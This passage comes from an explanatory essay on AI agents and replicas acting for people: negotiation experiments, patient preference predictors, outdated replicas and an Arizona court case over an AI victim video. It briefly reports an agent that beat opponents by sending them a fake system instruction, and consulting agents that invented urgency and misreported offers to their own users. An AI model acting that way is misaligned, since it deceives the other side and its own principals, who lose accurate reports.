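The trial closest to real commerce is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Each person's agent then had 100 dollars to spend and bargained with the other agents without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

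Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku on average and saved buyers $2.45. The median price in the market was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

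The participants barely noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. They were ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, though, so someone who preferred the Haiku bundle may have just liked the items more.

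These agents followed instructions rather than copying their principals. One employee wanted colleagues to think of him as nice, and another told his agent to start with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for sellers' asking prices, so people in this friendly market lost little by being nice. One agent did match its principal's taste closely, buying him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

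A competition led by MIT researchers tested instructions on a much larger scale, but without real goods. Participants wrote prompts for agents, which bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer in February 2025, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. An early version of the resulting paper, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), reported 253 participants. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports a final total of more than 180,000 negotiations, with entrants from over 40 countries.

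Warm agents reached more deals, while dominant ones got more from the deals they reached. An agent told to win by ruthless tactics did poorly because its opponents often walked away. Another did very well by sending opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers, from opening to final. A person would probably see through this, so a replica can inherit a shrewd negotiator's style and still fall for a trick that she wouldn't. "AI negotiators are not just digital versions of human negotiators," Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh. The competition can't show whether principals notice a bad deal, because the entrants wrote prompts to perform well, not to imitate themselves, and weren't selling their own belongings.

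*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied unequal agents in simulated purchases of electronics, vehicles and property. The agents only followed instructions. They did not act for real people, and no real money was involved. Compared with deals between two strong agents, weak agents earned about 9.5% less when selling to a strong one and paid about 2% more when buying from one. This comparison is based on 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

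The buyers' budgets also affected how hard they bargained. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and some paid more than the list price after revealing how much they had. These agents behaved as if their reservation price were a target rather than a limit. Some of the weakest models also exceeded their budgets, in up to 12% of cases.

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones avoid some of these errors. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated deals between companies in a supply chain. The weakest group of models accepted a loss-making contract in 22.4% of agreed deals, and the strongest group never did. But even when neither agent makes a loss, one can still get a much better price than the other, as in Anthropic's market.

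An agent can also reflect its principal without copying her. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained over a used Toyota worth between $18,000 and $22,000. Everyone had the same goal, and a better result earned a larger bonus. The results still varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Personal characteristics, which the agents never saw, explained about 17% of the variation. But some patterns, including some linked to gender, were the reverse of those in bargaining between people. A person's traits can therefore affect the price through the instructions she writes, even though the agent doesn't bargain as she would.

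None of these experiments tested a replica against an instructed agent working for the same person. They can't show whether Hanna's replica would concede as early as she does.

### Why a commitment has to hold

When Hanna's agent agrees to sell for 1,100 dollars, Omar can stop looking for a bike. If she can cancel whenever she likes, he can't safely stop, and the agreement is worth less to him.

Suppose another seller offers him an equally good bike for 1,120. He thinks there is a one in four chance that Hanna will cancel, by which time the other bike will have gone and the next one will cost 1,300. His expected cost of dealing with Hanna is

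0.75 × 1,100 + 0.25 × 1,300 = 1,150

He would do better to buy the other bike. To keep him, Hanna would have to lower her price to 1,060, so being free to change her mind costs her 40 dollars even if she never does.

Commitment matters during the bargaining too. When the agent calls 1,100 its final price, Omar has a reason to agree only if he believes it won't go lower. Hanna could make this believable by setting a limit the agent can't change and showing Omar that limit. But if Omar can afford only 1,050, she loses a sale she would have been glad to make.

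People often prefer to keep control even when it costs them money. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three for bonuses that averaged $4.50. In different games they could use an AI adviser, a coach that commented on their plans, or a delegate whose moves they couldn't veto. They earned the most on average with the delegate but preferred the adviser. The delegate pursued gains and was not modelled on a real person.

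Hanna could compromise by setting a confirmation threshold. The agent could close any sale at 1,000 dollars or more but would have to ask her about offers between 900 and 1,000. Omar would get an immediate, final answer to a good offer and a provisional answer to a poor one. The agent should tell him whether its answer is final but should not reveal the threshold, because he would then offer exactly 1,000. Some of the agents in Liu's test revealed their threshold, and the opponent exploited it.

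Asking the principal can also change how the agent bargains. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a simulated user and needed the user's consent to the final deal. Across 11,200 runs, consultation raised the payout to the user's side by 13.7% on average. When the user talked with the agent at the start but offered no further guidance, the gain was about half as large. Hanna might therefore benefit considerably from discussing the sale properly beforehand, without reserving a veto over every offer.

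When agents consulted their users, however, they roughly doubled their rate of misconduct towards the other side, such as inventing urgency, and misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of games. One agent reported an offer of 52 dollars when the real one was 48. Hanna's confirmation protects her only if she sees Omar's actual offer, so the software should show her his message alongside the agent's summary. Omar also needs protection, because Hanna's agent can claim that it must ask her when it has full authority to agree, or present her mild preference as a fixed limit.

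With a cooling-off period, the sale goes ahead unless Hanna cancels within a set time, much like the votes of Dana's delegate. With a confirmation threshold, it goes ahead only if she confirms it. The buyer has to wait during a cooling-off period on a deal he thought he had made, while with a threshold he at least knows that nothing is settled yet.

A shorter cancellation period or a cancellation fee reduces Omar's risk. In the example, a 120-dollar fee, paid to Omar if Hanna backs out, would lower his expected cost from 1,150 to 1,120 dollars, the price of the other bike. It would also discourage her from cancelling on a whim. For a 12-dollar item, the delay and the messages would probably be worse for both sides than an occasional bad deal. For the cargo bike, a few hours to cancel might be reasonable, provided Omar knows about them before he agrees. After that, Hanna could stop the agent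 from making further deals, but she would still owe Omar the bike.

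## Patients who cannot decide and replicas that are out of date

Hanna can refuse an offer her agent shows her, and Ines can complain when she comes home on Sunday, but an unconscious patient can do neither. Someone else has to choose her treatment, often within days, and may never learn whether she would have agreed.

Suppose Ines has a stroke on the mountain. A week later she is unconscious in hospital, on a ventilator, and the doctors ask her daughter Clara whether to keep her on it. Clara isn't sure what her mother would want, but she has access to the replica.

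### Substituted judgement and durable powers

Many western countries follow roughly the same order when a patient can't decide, as *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* explains. Doctors first look for an advance directive, in which the patient has stated which treatments she would accept or refuse. If there isn't one, a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides by substituted judgement, which means making the choice the patient would have made. A surrogate who knows too little about her wishes chooses what would be best for her, a standard called best interests. In the United States, at least 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

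*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she could, and the moral claim that other people should follow that decision. A replica can help only with the question. The claim resembles the prediction argument that failed for Ines's vote, but it is stronger in a hospital. The cooperative could leave Ines's vote uncast, but Clara and the doctors can't avoid deciding, because leaving the ventilator on is also a choice.

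An ordinary power of attorney can't help Ines now, because under traditional agency law an agent's authority ends when the principal loses the capacity to decide. A durable power of attorney survives that loss, and some take effect only then. It names someone to make choices, whereas a directive records the choices themselves. It is also the closest equivalent in existing law to authorising a medical replica, because the principal makes the appointment while she still has capacity. But it appoints a person, who can question the doctors and answer to a court. If Ines had wanted her replica involved, she could have appointed Clara and asked her to consult the replica.

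The appointed person's power depends on the country. Singapore's version, the lasting power of attorney, takes effect when someone loses capacity. But doctors there don't have to follow the appointed person's instructions about resuscitation (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*). They consider the patient's best interests instead.

### How often surrogates are right

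Surrogates correctly predict which treatments a patient would want about 68% of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises the best-known evidence, a review of 16 studies that the same researchers had published the year before. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described illnesses to the patients, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked which treatments they would want, while the surrogates separately predicted their answers. Clara could also be wrong about her mother's wishes, even if she expects to know them better than any software does.

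*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports a margin of error of 63% to 72% for that figure. Surrogates did better on questions about the patient's current health (79%) than on questions about dementia (58%). Patients with dementia are among the most likely to need a surrogate.

Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Clara could come away from such a discussion more confident but no more accurate. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

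Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, write that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance". This is close to true for dementia, but 68% accuracy is clearly better than guessing whether a patient wants a treatment. Surrogates are still wrong nearly one time in three, and they may do worse in real emergencies, when they are frightened and have to take in a lot of medical information.

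### Predictors built on surveys and on the patient's own words

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that everybody would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that nobody would want it otherwise. The rule was right 78.5% of the time. Surrogates knew the patients but were no more accurate, at 78.4% in the same scenarios. These scenarios were probably easier than those in the full review.

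The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined tool, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) explains that it would begin with large surveys. People would report their age, education, religion, health and values, and say which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then learn which characteristics go with which choices. Clara's doctors would enter her mother's details and condition, and the model might estimate that 80% of similar people would want the ventilator switched off.

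Critics object that this is the wrong kind of evidence, however accurate it is. Ines's age and education are not her reasons for refusing a treatment, and she may belong to the other 20%. To meet this objection, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version called the P4, a language model that would be fine-tuned on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, recorded conversations with doctors and answers to questionnaires. It would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to reach the decision, and how sure she would be about both. The builder could give her medical answers more weight than her shopping history by repeating them more often in training.

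For example, Ines might have spent months visiting a friend on a ventilator and written to her sister about it. The survey-based predictor would not use her letters, but the personalised one might use them to predict that she would refuse, even if most women like her would not.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) add that the predictor could draw on material from the weeks before the illness, when relatives may not have seen the patient. It would offer some guidance about patients who have no relatives. It could also comfort a daughter who feels that she alone is responsible for whether her mother lives. The predictor doesn't have to be more accurate than a surrogate to provide these benefits, although Earp and colleagues accept that greater accuracy would make the best case for it.

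### Objections to the personalised predictor

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 faces a dilemma. If Ines once wrote that she would never want to live on a ventilator, Clara should read that message. If Ines wrote nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with what people in general say, in her style, and Clara won't be able to tell. Fine-tuning also discards each message's date, recipient and circumstances, so a joke from fifteen years ago can count for as much as a serious letter from last spring.

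Marchegiani would instead have software search the patient's records and show relevant statements word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would decide what the statements mean.

Her argument works well for the two cases she describes, but a lot of evidence falls between them. Ines may never have mentioned ventilators but have written hundreds of messages about independence, pain and her dislike of hospitals. No single message settles the question, and a model might combine them better than an exhausted daughter could. Researchers can test this. Until they show that the model does better, Marchegiani's approach has the advantage that Clara can see how thin the evidence is.

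Other critics say that a predictor can't respect a patient's reasons because it doesn't understand them. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing what a patient wanted is useful even if nobody knows why. They add that the predictor could offer reasons for people to check. In their example, it cites a 1990 email in which a patient called John, after a friend's father had a stroke, wrote that he would never want to live like that. But a model can also produce a made-up reason, so for the family to check it, the software would have to show them the email itself, as Marchegiani's does.

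Medical records may also misrepresent some groups of patients. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects historical mistrust and cultural differences. If one woman signs no order because she wants resuscitation, and another signs none because she is afraid doctors would then neglect her, their records look the same. A predictor trained on those records could mistake the second woman's fear for a wish to be resuscitated.

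People also disagree about what the predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues think it should sometimes depart from the choice a patient would make. If someone has always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles, they think it should recommend the treatment that fits his deeper values. This is sensible for needles, but somebody then has to decide which of Ines's reactions express her values and which are lapses. Comparing the predictor's answers with Ines's own wouldn't show whether that person had decided correctly.

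Funer and Hempeler worry that enthusiasm for predictors will distract from helping people write advance directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of effort have persuaded few people to write them, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions. They also discuss having the predictor draft a directive while the patient is well, which she would then correct and approve. By approving it, she would make the decision herself, which a prediction alone doesn't allow.

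### What the tests have found

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues trained three conventional machine learning models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model used demographics, another used information that health records would usually contain, and the third used richer information about personal preferences. All three were better than the participants' partners at predicting whether the participants would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped, and the most accurate model was right 70.6% of the time.

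That is only slightly above the 68% average for surrogates in the earlier review, and always predicting the more common answer might have scored nearly as well.

Sim and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4o with 15 people aged 41 to 68. Each participant told it which daily activities mattered to them, what they wanted from their care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then decided for or against resuscitation in five scenarios, ranging from a treatable illness to the last weeks of a terminal one, and saw the model's recommendation after each decision. They said the recommendation matched what they would want in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%).

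In nine of those 65 cases, however, the participant had first chosen the opposite. These participants may have learnt something from the model's reasoning, or they may have given in to a fluent argument. The model matched people's first choices in only 56 of the 75 cases, or about 75%. Going by the decisions that Sim and colleagues list, predicting the most common choice in each scenario would have matched 53. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a project developing this approach further, gives the 86.7% figure without mentioning the changes of mind.

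A few examples of a person's choices may not be enough to personalise a language model. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave models 20 examples of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples improved the predictions little or not at all. A small conventional program trained on the same 20 examples was right about 82% of the time, so the examples contained useful information that the language models did not use.

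*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports a better result for GPT-4, which predicted 70.5% of simulated patients' choices. In another of its experiments, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. According to *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, such results come from data in which patients have similar preferences, so they don't show that the model can tell one patient's wishes from another's.

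Earp and colleagues are also encouraged by the replicas that Park and colleagues built from interviews. They suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates manage. But 85% is the normalised figure; the replicas matched only about 69% of people's actual answers, almost the same as the surrogates' 68%, and the questions weren't about medical treatment.

### Advising the surrogate or replacing her

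Shalowitz and colleagues describe three ways to use a predictor. It could advise the surrogate, it could replace the surrogate, or people could say in their directives whether they would prefer the predictor or the surrogate to decide. Earp and colleagues want it to advise, with relatives and doctors remaining responsible.

A rough calculation shows how much advice of this quality would help. Suppose Clara is right 68% of the time and the predictor 70%, the choice is yes or no, and their errors are independent. They would agree in about 57% of cases and be right in about 83% of those. In the other 43%, the predictor would be right 52% of the time and Clara 48%.

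The predictor would therefore be most useful for helping Clara judge when she can be fairly confident. If its prediction differed from hers, she would have almost no reason to adopt it, but good reason to look for more evidence. In practice, a match would probably be weaker evidence than this suggests, because both predictions may be based on what most people want.

Replacing Clara would raise accuracy by only two percentage points, and the hospital would lose someone who can ask about the chances of recovery, remember a conversation nobody wrote down, and notice if her mother starts to respond. Clara can also explain the decision to the rest of the family and take responsibility for it.

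Advice can turn into a decision, though, if the person receiving it doesn't dare to ignore it. Critics cited by Earp and colleagues fear that a family will find it hard to resist what looks like a direct answer, and that relatives who disagree will feel they have to prove the predictor wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to justify disagreeing with doctors, and that families can refuse to consult the predictor. Earp and colleagues also hope that a disagreement could reveal a relative who is following his own wishes instead of the patient's. As a simple precaution, Clara could write down her own view before she sees the prediction, as the participants in Singapore did.

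The case for letting a predictor decide is strongest when no relative or friend is available to choose for the patient. Six of the 15 people in the study by Sim and colleagues could not name anyone they would trust to act for them. A doctor or public guardian who has never met the patient may then have to choose. Even then, the guardian could use the prediction as evidence and stay responsible for the choice.

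A patient might also ask for the predictor to decide. Ines could write in her directive that she would rather rely on it than burden Clara. Her wish would deserve respect, because people can care about how a decision is made as well as about the result. But she would need to know that such systems have been about 70% accurate in tests, and that nobody has tested them on patients in her condition.

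### Margo's earlier wishes and her present life

All of this assumes that other people should do what the patient wanted before she fell ill. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended that assumption in 1993 with the case of Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. Shelton and Geppert (2024), in *Advance directives in dementia care*, describe her as eating heartily and happily looking at the same magazines for hours. Before her illness, she had said clearly that she did not want her life extended if she developed advanced dementia. Now she has pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

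Dworkin thought the doctors should follow Margo's earlier wishes. He distinguished experiential interests, which concern the pleasure of doing something, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life go well as a whole. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* gives the example of someone who plays golf for fun and doesn't think people who dislike it are making a mistake. But people can be mistaken about what makes their lives worthwhile, and they are worse off if they miss it. Margo's magazines serve her experiential interests, while her directive expresses her critical ones, which Dworkin considered more important. According to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, he thought overriding the directive would be crueller than withholding the antibiotics, because it would violate her autonomy and dignity.

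Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten a patient's death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. The woman with the magazines is the one who needs the antibiotics, and she shows no wish to die. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, also argues for limits on directives because deciding in advance has shortcomings and society has a duty to protect people with disabilities.

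The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska rejects Dworkin's premise that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. If a patient still cares about something, such as being kind to other residents, her present values may count for more than the pleasure she gets from a sandwich. The weight her directive deserves may then depend on how far the disease has progressed.

Suppose Margo had made a replica in the year she wrote her directive. If her family asked it about the antibiotics, it would refuse them in her voice. This wouldn't settle the disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser, because both already accept that she would have refused at the time. It also wouldn't be independent evidence of her wishes, since the replica and the directive both come from Margo at the same age. But it could easily sway her family, who would hear a lucid Margo argue for her own death when she could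 no longer respond herself.

The predictor that Earp and colleagues propose is also meant to recover the wishes a patient held when she was last autonomous, so its design favours Dworkin's answer before anybody has discussed the question. Earp and colleagues do say that surrogates should ask about the patient's current attitudes, as far as she can express them. For Margo, this means somebody has to watch how she lives now and speak up for that life. A replica of the present Margo would be little help, because her family can already see that she is content.

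### Experiences that change what people value

The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives another reason to distrust a replica from an earlier date. Paul discusses experiences, such as becoming a parent, that people can't fully imagine beforehand and that change what they care about. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't know what it will be like for her, and the values she uses to decide may change once she becomes a mother.

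A severe stroke may be such an experience. Suppose Ines wrote at 65 that she would rather die than need help washing. After the stroke, she might mind needing help far less than she expected, and want to see her granddaughter grow up. A replica made before the stroke would still refuse treatment. Giving it more of her emails wouldn't correct this, because she wrote them all before she knew what disability would be like for her.

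A builder could try to simulate the change with data on how other stroke patients' values shifted. But the replica would then be predicting what people in general come to want, which was the original objection to the survey-based predictor. It would also be speaking for a future Ines who had not authorised it to do so.

Paul's argument applies to directives as well, since Ines would lack the same knowledge when she signed one. But by signing, she would at least be deciding to accept that risk. The argument matters less when the patient will soon recover. If Ines were under anaesthetic for two hours, she would probably wake up with the same values, and a recent record of them would be a good guide.

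### Three ways a replica becomes out of date

The person can change while the replica stays the same. Ines might lose her faith, fall in love, or grow tired of hospitals. Adding new material to the replica's record helps only if she has written or said something about the change, so someone still has to ask her what she thinks now.

The supplier can also update the model while Ines and her record stay the same, which may change the replica's answers to questions the record barely covers. A builder could keep a list of questions that Ines has answered herself, ask the replica those questions after every update, and suspend it if too many of its answers have changed. Keeping the old model avoids the problem as long as the supplier supports that model.

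A replica can also learn from its own outputs. Suppose Ines's replica answers a friend's email and writes, wrongly, that she would never want a ventilator. The software files the email under her name. When it next searches the archive or retrains the model, it treats that sentence as evidence of what she thinks. The mistake now appears twice, which makes it look well supported. To prevent this, the software should mark everything the replica wrote and leave it out of the record unless Ines has confirmed it.

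Even her confirmation may not be independent. The model had prompted each of the nine changes of mind in the study by Sim and colleagues, yet each could be recorded as the person's own view.

A simple calculation shows how quickly changes in the person could add up. Suppose 10% of the answers that Ines has not yet changed do change each year, and that she never changes any of them back. After five years, the share that is still the same is

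0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

If the replica was right on 85% of questions when she made it, and changed answers are spread evenly over the questions, it is now right on about

0.85 × 0.59 = 0.50

So the replica would be wrong about half the time, although it had not changed. This estimate leaves out answers that were wrong at first but became right by chance when Ines changed her mind. If every question had a yes-or-no answer, these would add about six percentage points, and the replica would be right 56% of the time.

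### How stable treatment wishes are

The 10% rate is only an illustration, and real wishes about treatment don't change so evenly. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point.

The review counted any change, so a patient who wavered once and then returned to her first answer counted as unstable. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed their answers was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions. Earlier reviews had found wishes to be stable, but they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

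One study in the review asked patients about their goals twice over six years and found that fewer than a quarter had changed them. If they changed at a steady rate, that would be less than 5% a year. At 5%, a replica that was right 85% of the time at first would still be right about 66% of the time after five years. But Murali and colleagues also mention a study outside their review that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours. The patients' answers rose and fell with their health and mood, so a replica made on a bad day could preserve a wish the patient no longer held the next morning.

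Patients' preferences often changed after events in their lives. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, heart patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, a research review, notes that most participants were white, lived in the community, and came from North America or Europe. The rates of change may differ in other regions and in nursing homes, where many people with dementia live.

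### Expiry dates and periodic reconfirmation

One way to deal with an ageing replica is to give its authority an expiry date. Suppose Ines doesn't want her replica to decide anything once its accuracy falls below 70%. If it starts at 85% and 10% of her answers change each year, it will reach that limit in just under two years, or in nearly four if 5% change. Nobody would know her actual rate beforehand, so a cautious first term might be one year, with a longer one if her answers turned out to be stable.

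Wishes often change after an event, so some events should also end the term early. For a medical replica, these include a serious diagnosis, a stay in hospital and the death of a partner. A major update to the model should end the term too, even if nothing has happened to Ines.

To renew the replica's authority, Ines would have to confirm that it still represents her. Clicking a button once a year would show very little, so she should answer a set of questions before seeing the replica's answers, which could sway her. But a test of 20 questions gives only a rough measure of accuracy, typically off by about eight percentage points for a replica that is right 85% of the time. The questions would be more useful if they covered the decisions the replica is most likely to face, such as resuscitation, ventilation and feeding tubes. Her answers could then go straight into an advance directive, and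 Clara would need the replica only for situations the directive didn't cover.

A patient can't reconfirm her replica after she loses capacity or dies. If the replica then expired on schedule, someone with slowly advancing dementia could lose it just when her family first needed it. If it never expired, it could go on refusing antibiotics for Margo for ten years. A reasonable compromise is to let the replica's authority to decide lapse but allow the family to consult it as dated evidence. Clara would see when Ines last confirmed the replica's answers and what had happened to Ines since. Clara would keep her own authority under a durable power of attorney, and if Ines woke up, Clara could take account of whatever Ines could express.

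## Speaking for the dead

If Ines recovered from her stroke, she could tell Clara that the replica had got her wrong. Dead people can't correct their replicas, so the living have to decide how far to trust a statement made in a dead person's name. An Arizona appeals court had to make that decision in September 2026, after a judge had watched an AI video of a dead man before sentencing his killer.

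### State v. Horcasitas

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation at a traffic light. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but the verdicts were set aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter.

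*AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) describes the sentencing hearing that Judge Todd Lang held on 1 May 2025. Nearly 50 people had written to the judge about Pelkey, and ten spoke. His sister, Stacey Wales, went last and played a video of almost four minutes. Her husband and his business partner had animated a photograph of Pelkey and given it his voice. They had made similar videos of dead chief executives and founders for corporate clients.

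Wales wrote the script herself. The figure in the video first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It then told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness and in a God who forgives. Wales didn't have it say that it forgave him. She told Martinson she thought her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, but that this was a personal choice and she wasn't going to make it for him. She also left out any view on the sentence because she didn't know how many years her brother would have wanted.

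Lang attributed views to Pelkey that Wales had not written into the statement. "I loved that AI," he said, and he praised Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas", although the avatar never said that it forgave him. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him telling the family that they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it", so he knew the words came from them. But he also said that the family had demanded the maximum sentence and that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for it. Wales had left out the question of the sentence because she didn't know her brother's view, and Lang treated the omission as evidence of that view.

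Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter. Press reports disagree about whether this was the maximum. Martinson gives a range of seven to 21 years, while *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) calls 10.5 years the maximum. Bot Mutiny's account of the appeal ruling explains the discrepancy. The presumptive term, the normal sentence for the offence, was 10.5 years, and Lang could have exceeded it only if prosecutors had alleged aggravating factors, which they had not.

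Reports also differ on what the prosecutors wanted. WOKV reported that they asked for nine and a half years, and ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reported that Lang had added a year to their request. According to the ruling, the prosecutors asked for nine years and the defence asked for seven. The prosecutors also wanted Horcasitas to serve more than two further years for endangerment after that sentence. Lang let the two sentences run concurrently, so Horcasitas will spend less time in prison than the state requested, according to the defence lawyer.

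That lawyer, Jason Lamm, had not objected to the video. He told Martinson that victims have so much freedom in their statements that he had no basis to object. Arizona also doesn't require victims to disclose their statements before the hearing. Lamm filed a notice of appeal within hours, but because nobody had objected at the time, the appeal judges could step in only for "fundamental error", a test that few unraised mistakes meet.

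On 30 September 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, threw out the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new hearing. They held that the video had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. They could not tell exactly how it had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it had played a role.

The video's message of forgiveness could still have led to a longer sentence than the prosecutors wanted. Lamm believes the video cancelled out points in his client's favour, such as remorse and a clean record. A victim who appears kind and forgiving may also make the killing seem worse. Wales thinks critics have been unfair to the judge. Wales says the judge spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, but the remarks the appeal judges quoted refer to it several times.

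KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* reports that prosecutors are appealing the ruling to the state Supreme Court. If it stands, Gault writes, the same judge will resentence Horcasitas, and Wales is prepared to read her brother's script herself.

### Records, beliefs and invented statements

Pelkey's brother had read the court something Pelkey wrote, and the AI video included real footage of Pelkey. Both record what he said or did while he was alive. A relative can also tell a judge what she believes he would have said, and everyone will understand that the belief is hers. But the AI figure said "I believe in forgiveness" with Pelkey's face and voice, as if he had made a statement about his own killing.

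The appeal judges accepted the real footage. They compared the rest of the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, from an earlier Arizona case, *State v. Rose*. Those photographs had come close to being too prejudicial, but they showed a real event, whereas the AI video presented thoughts that the victim's sister had imagined for him. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, identifies attributing these thoughts to him as the central problem.

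It also explains why the figure's opening words didn't make the video acceptable. The figure disclosed that it was made with AI, then called itself "a true representation" of Pelkey. A viewer can learn from such a label how the picture was made, but not who chose the words. The judges wrote that no disclaimer could cure the error.

According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family argued that the video clearly credited Wales and was no different from other videos that families show at sentencing. The state added that she had been close to her brother and that the script fitted what he had written. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because many scripts would have fitted. Wales says that her brother believed in accountability as well as forgiveness, so another relative could have drawn on those beliefs to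 write a plea for a long sentence.

A better objection to the ruling is that the judge will learn nothing new when Wales reads the same words aloud. Her lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, told Martinson that the video was not much different from a slideshow, and that Arizona law lets victims choose the form of their statements. But when Wales reads the script, Lang will know that she is speaking. He can consider how well a sister knows her brother's mind, and allow for her wish to sway him, which she told Gault about. Lang might have heard forgiveness in the words no matter who spoke them. Still, he credited Pelkey with forgiveness, the one thing the scriptwriter had refused to have him say, which suggests that the face and voice affected what Lang took from the words.

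### Whether an accurate model would have done better

The Pelkey video was closer to a scripted deepfake than to a replica, since Wales wrote the lines and the software supplied only the appearance and sound. The court did not have to consider a model that predicts what a victim would say. Melanie Foote, of Kentucky's public defence agency, told Martinson that she fears judges will admit statements generated from a dead person's texts and emails without understanding how they differ from this video.

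If the family had instead built a replica from Pelkey's messages, and it had matched 90% of his known answers on other subjects, the state would have had test results to show the court. The words would also no longer have been his sister's imaginings. That would have answered part of the ruling. But Pelkey never said how he felt about being killed, so nobody could have tested the replica on that question. Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's top public defender, points out that trauma can change lifelong views. She mentions people who had always supported the death penalty and changed their minds after someone murdered a relative. A high score on everyday questions would therefore be weak evidence of how a shooting victim would feel towards the man who shot him.

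The replica would also still say "I" on behalf of someone who had made no statement, and it would be harder to question. Wales can explain why she left out an explicit pardon. If a family ran a model ten times and chose the version they liked best, nobody in court could tell from the result how much their choice had shaped it.

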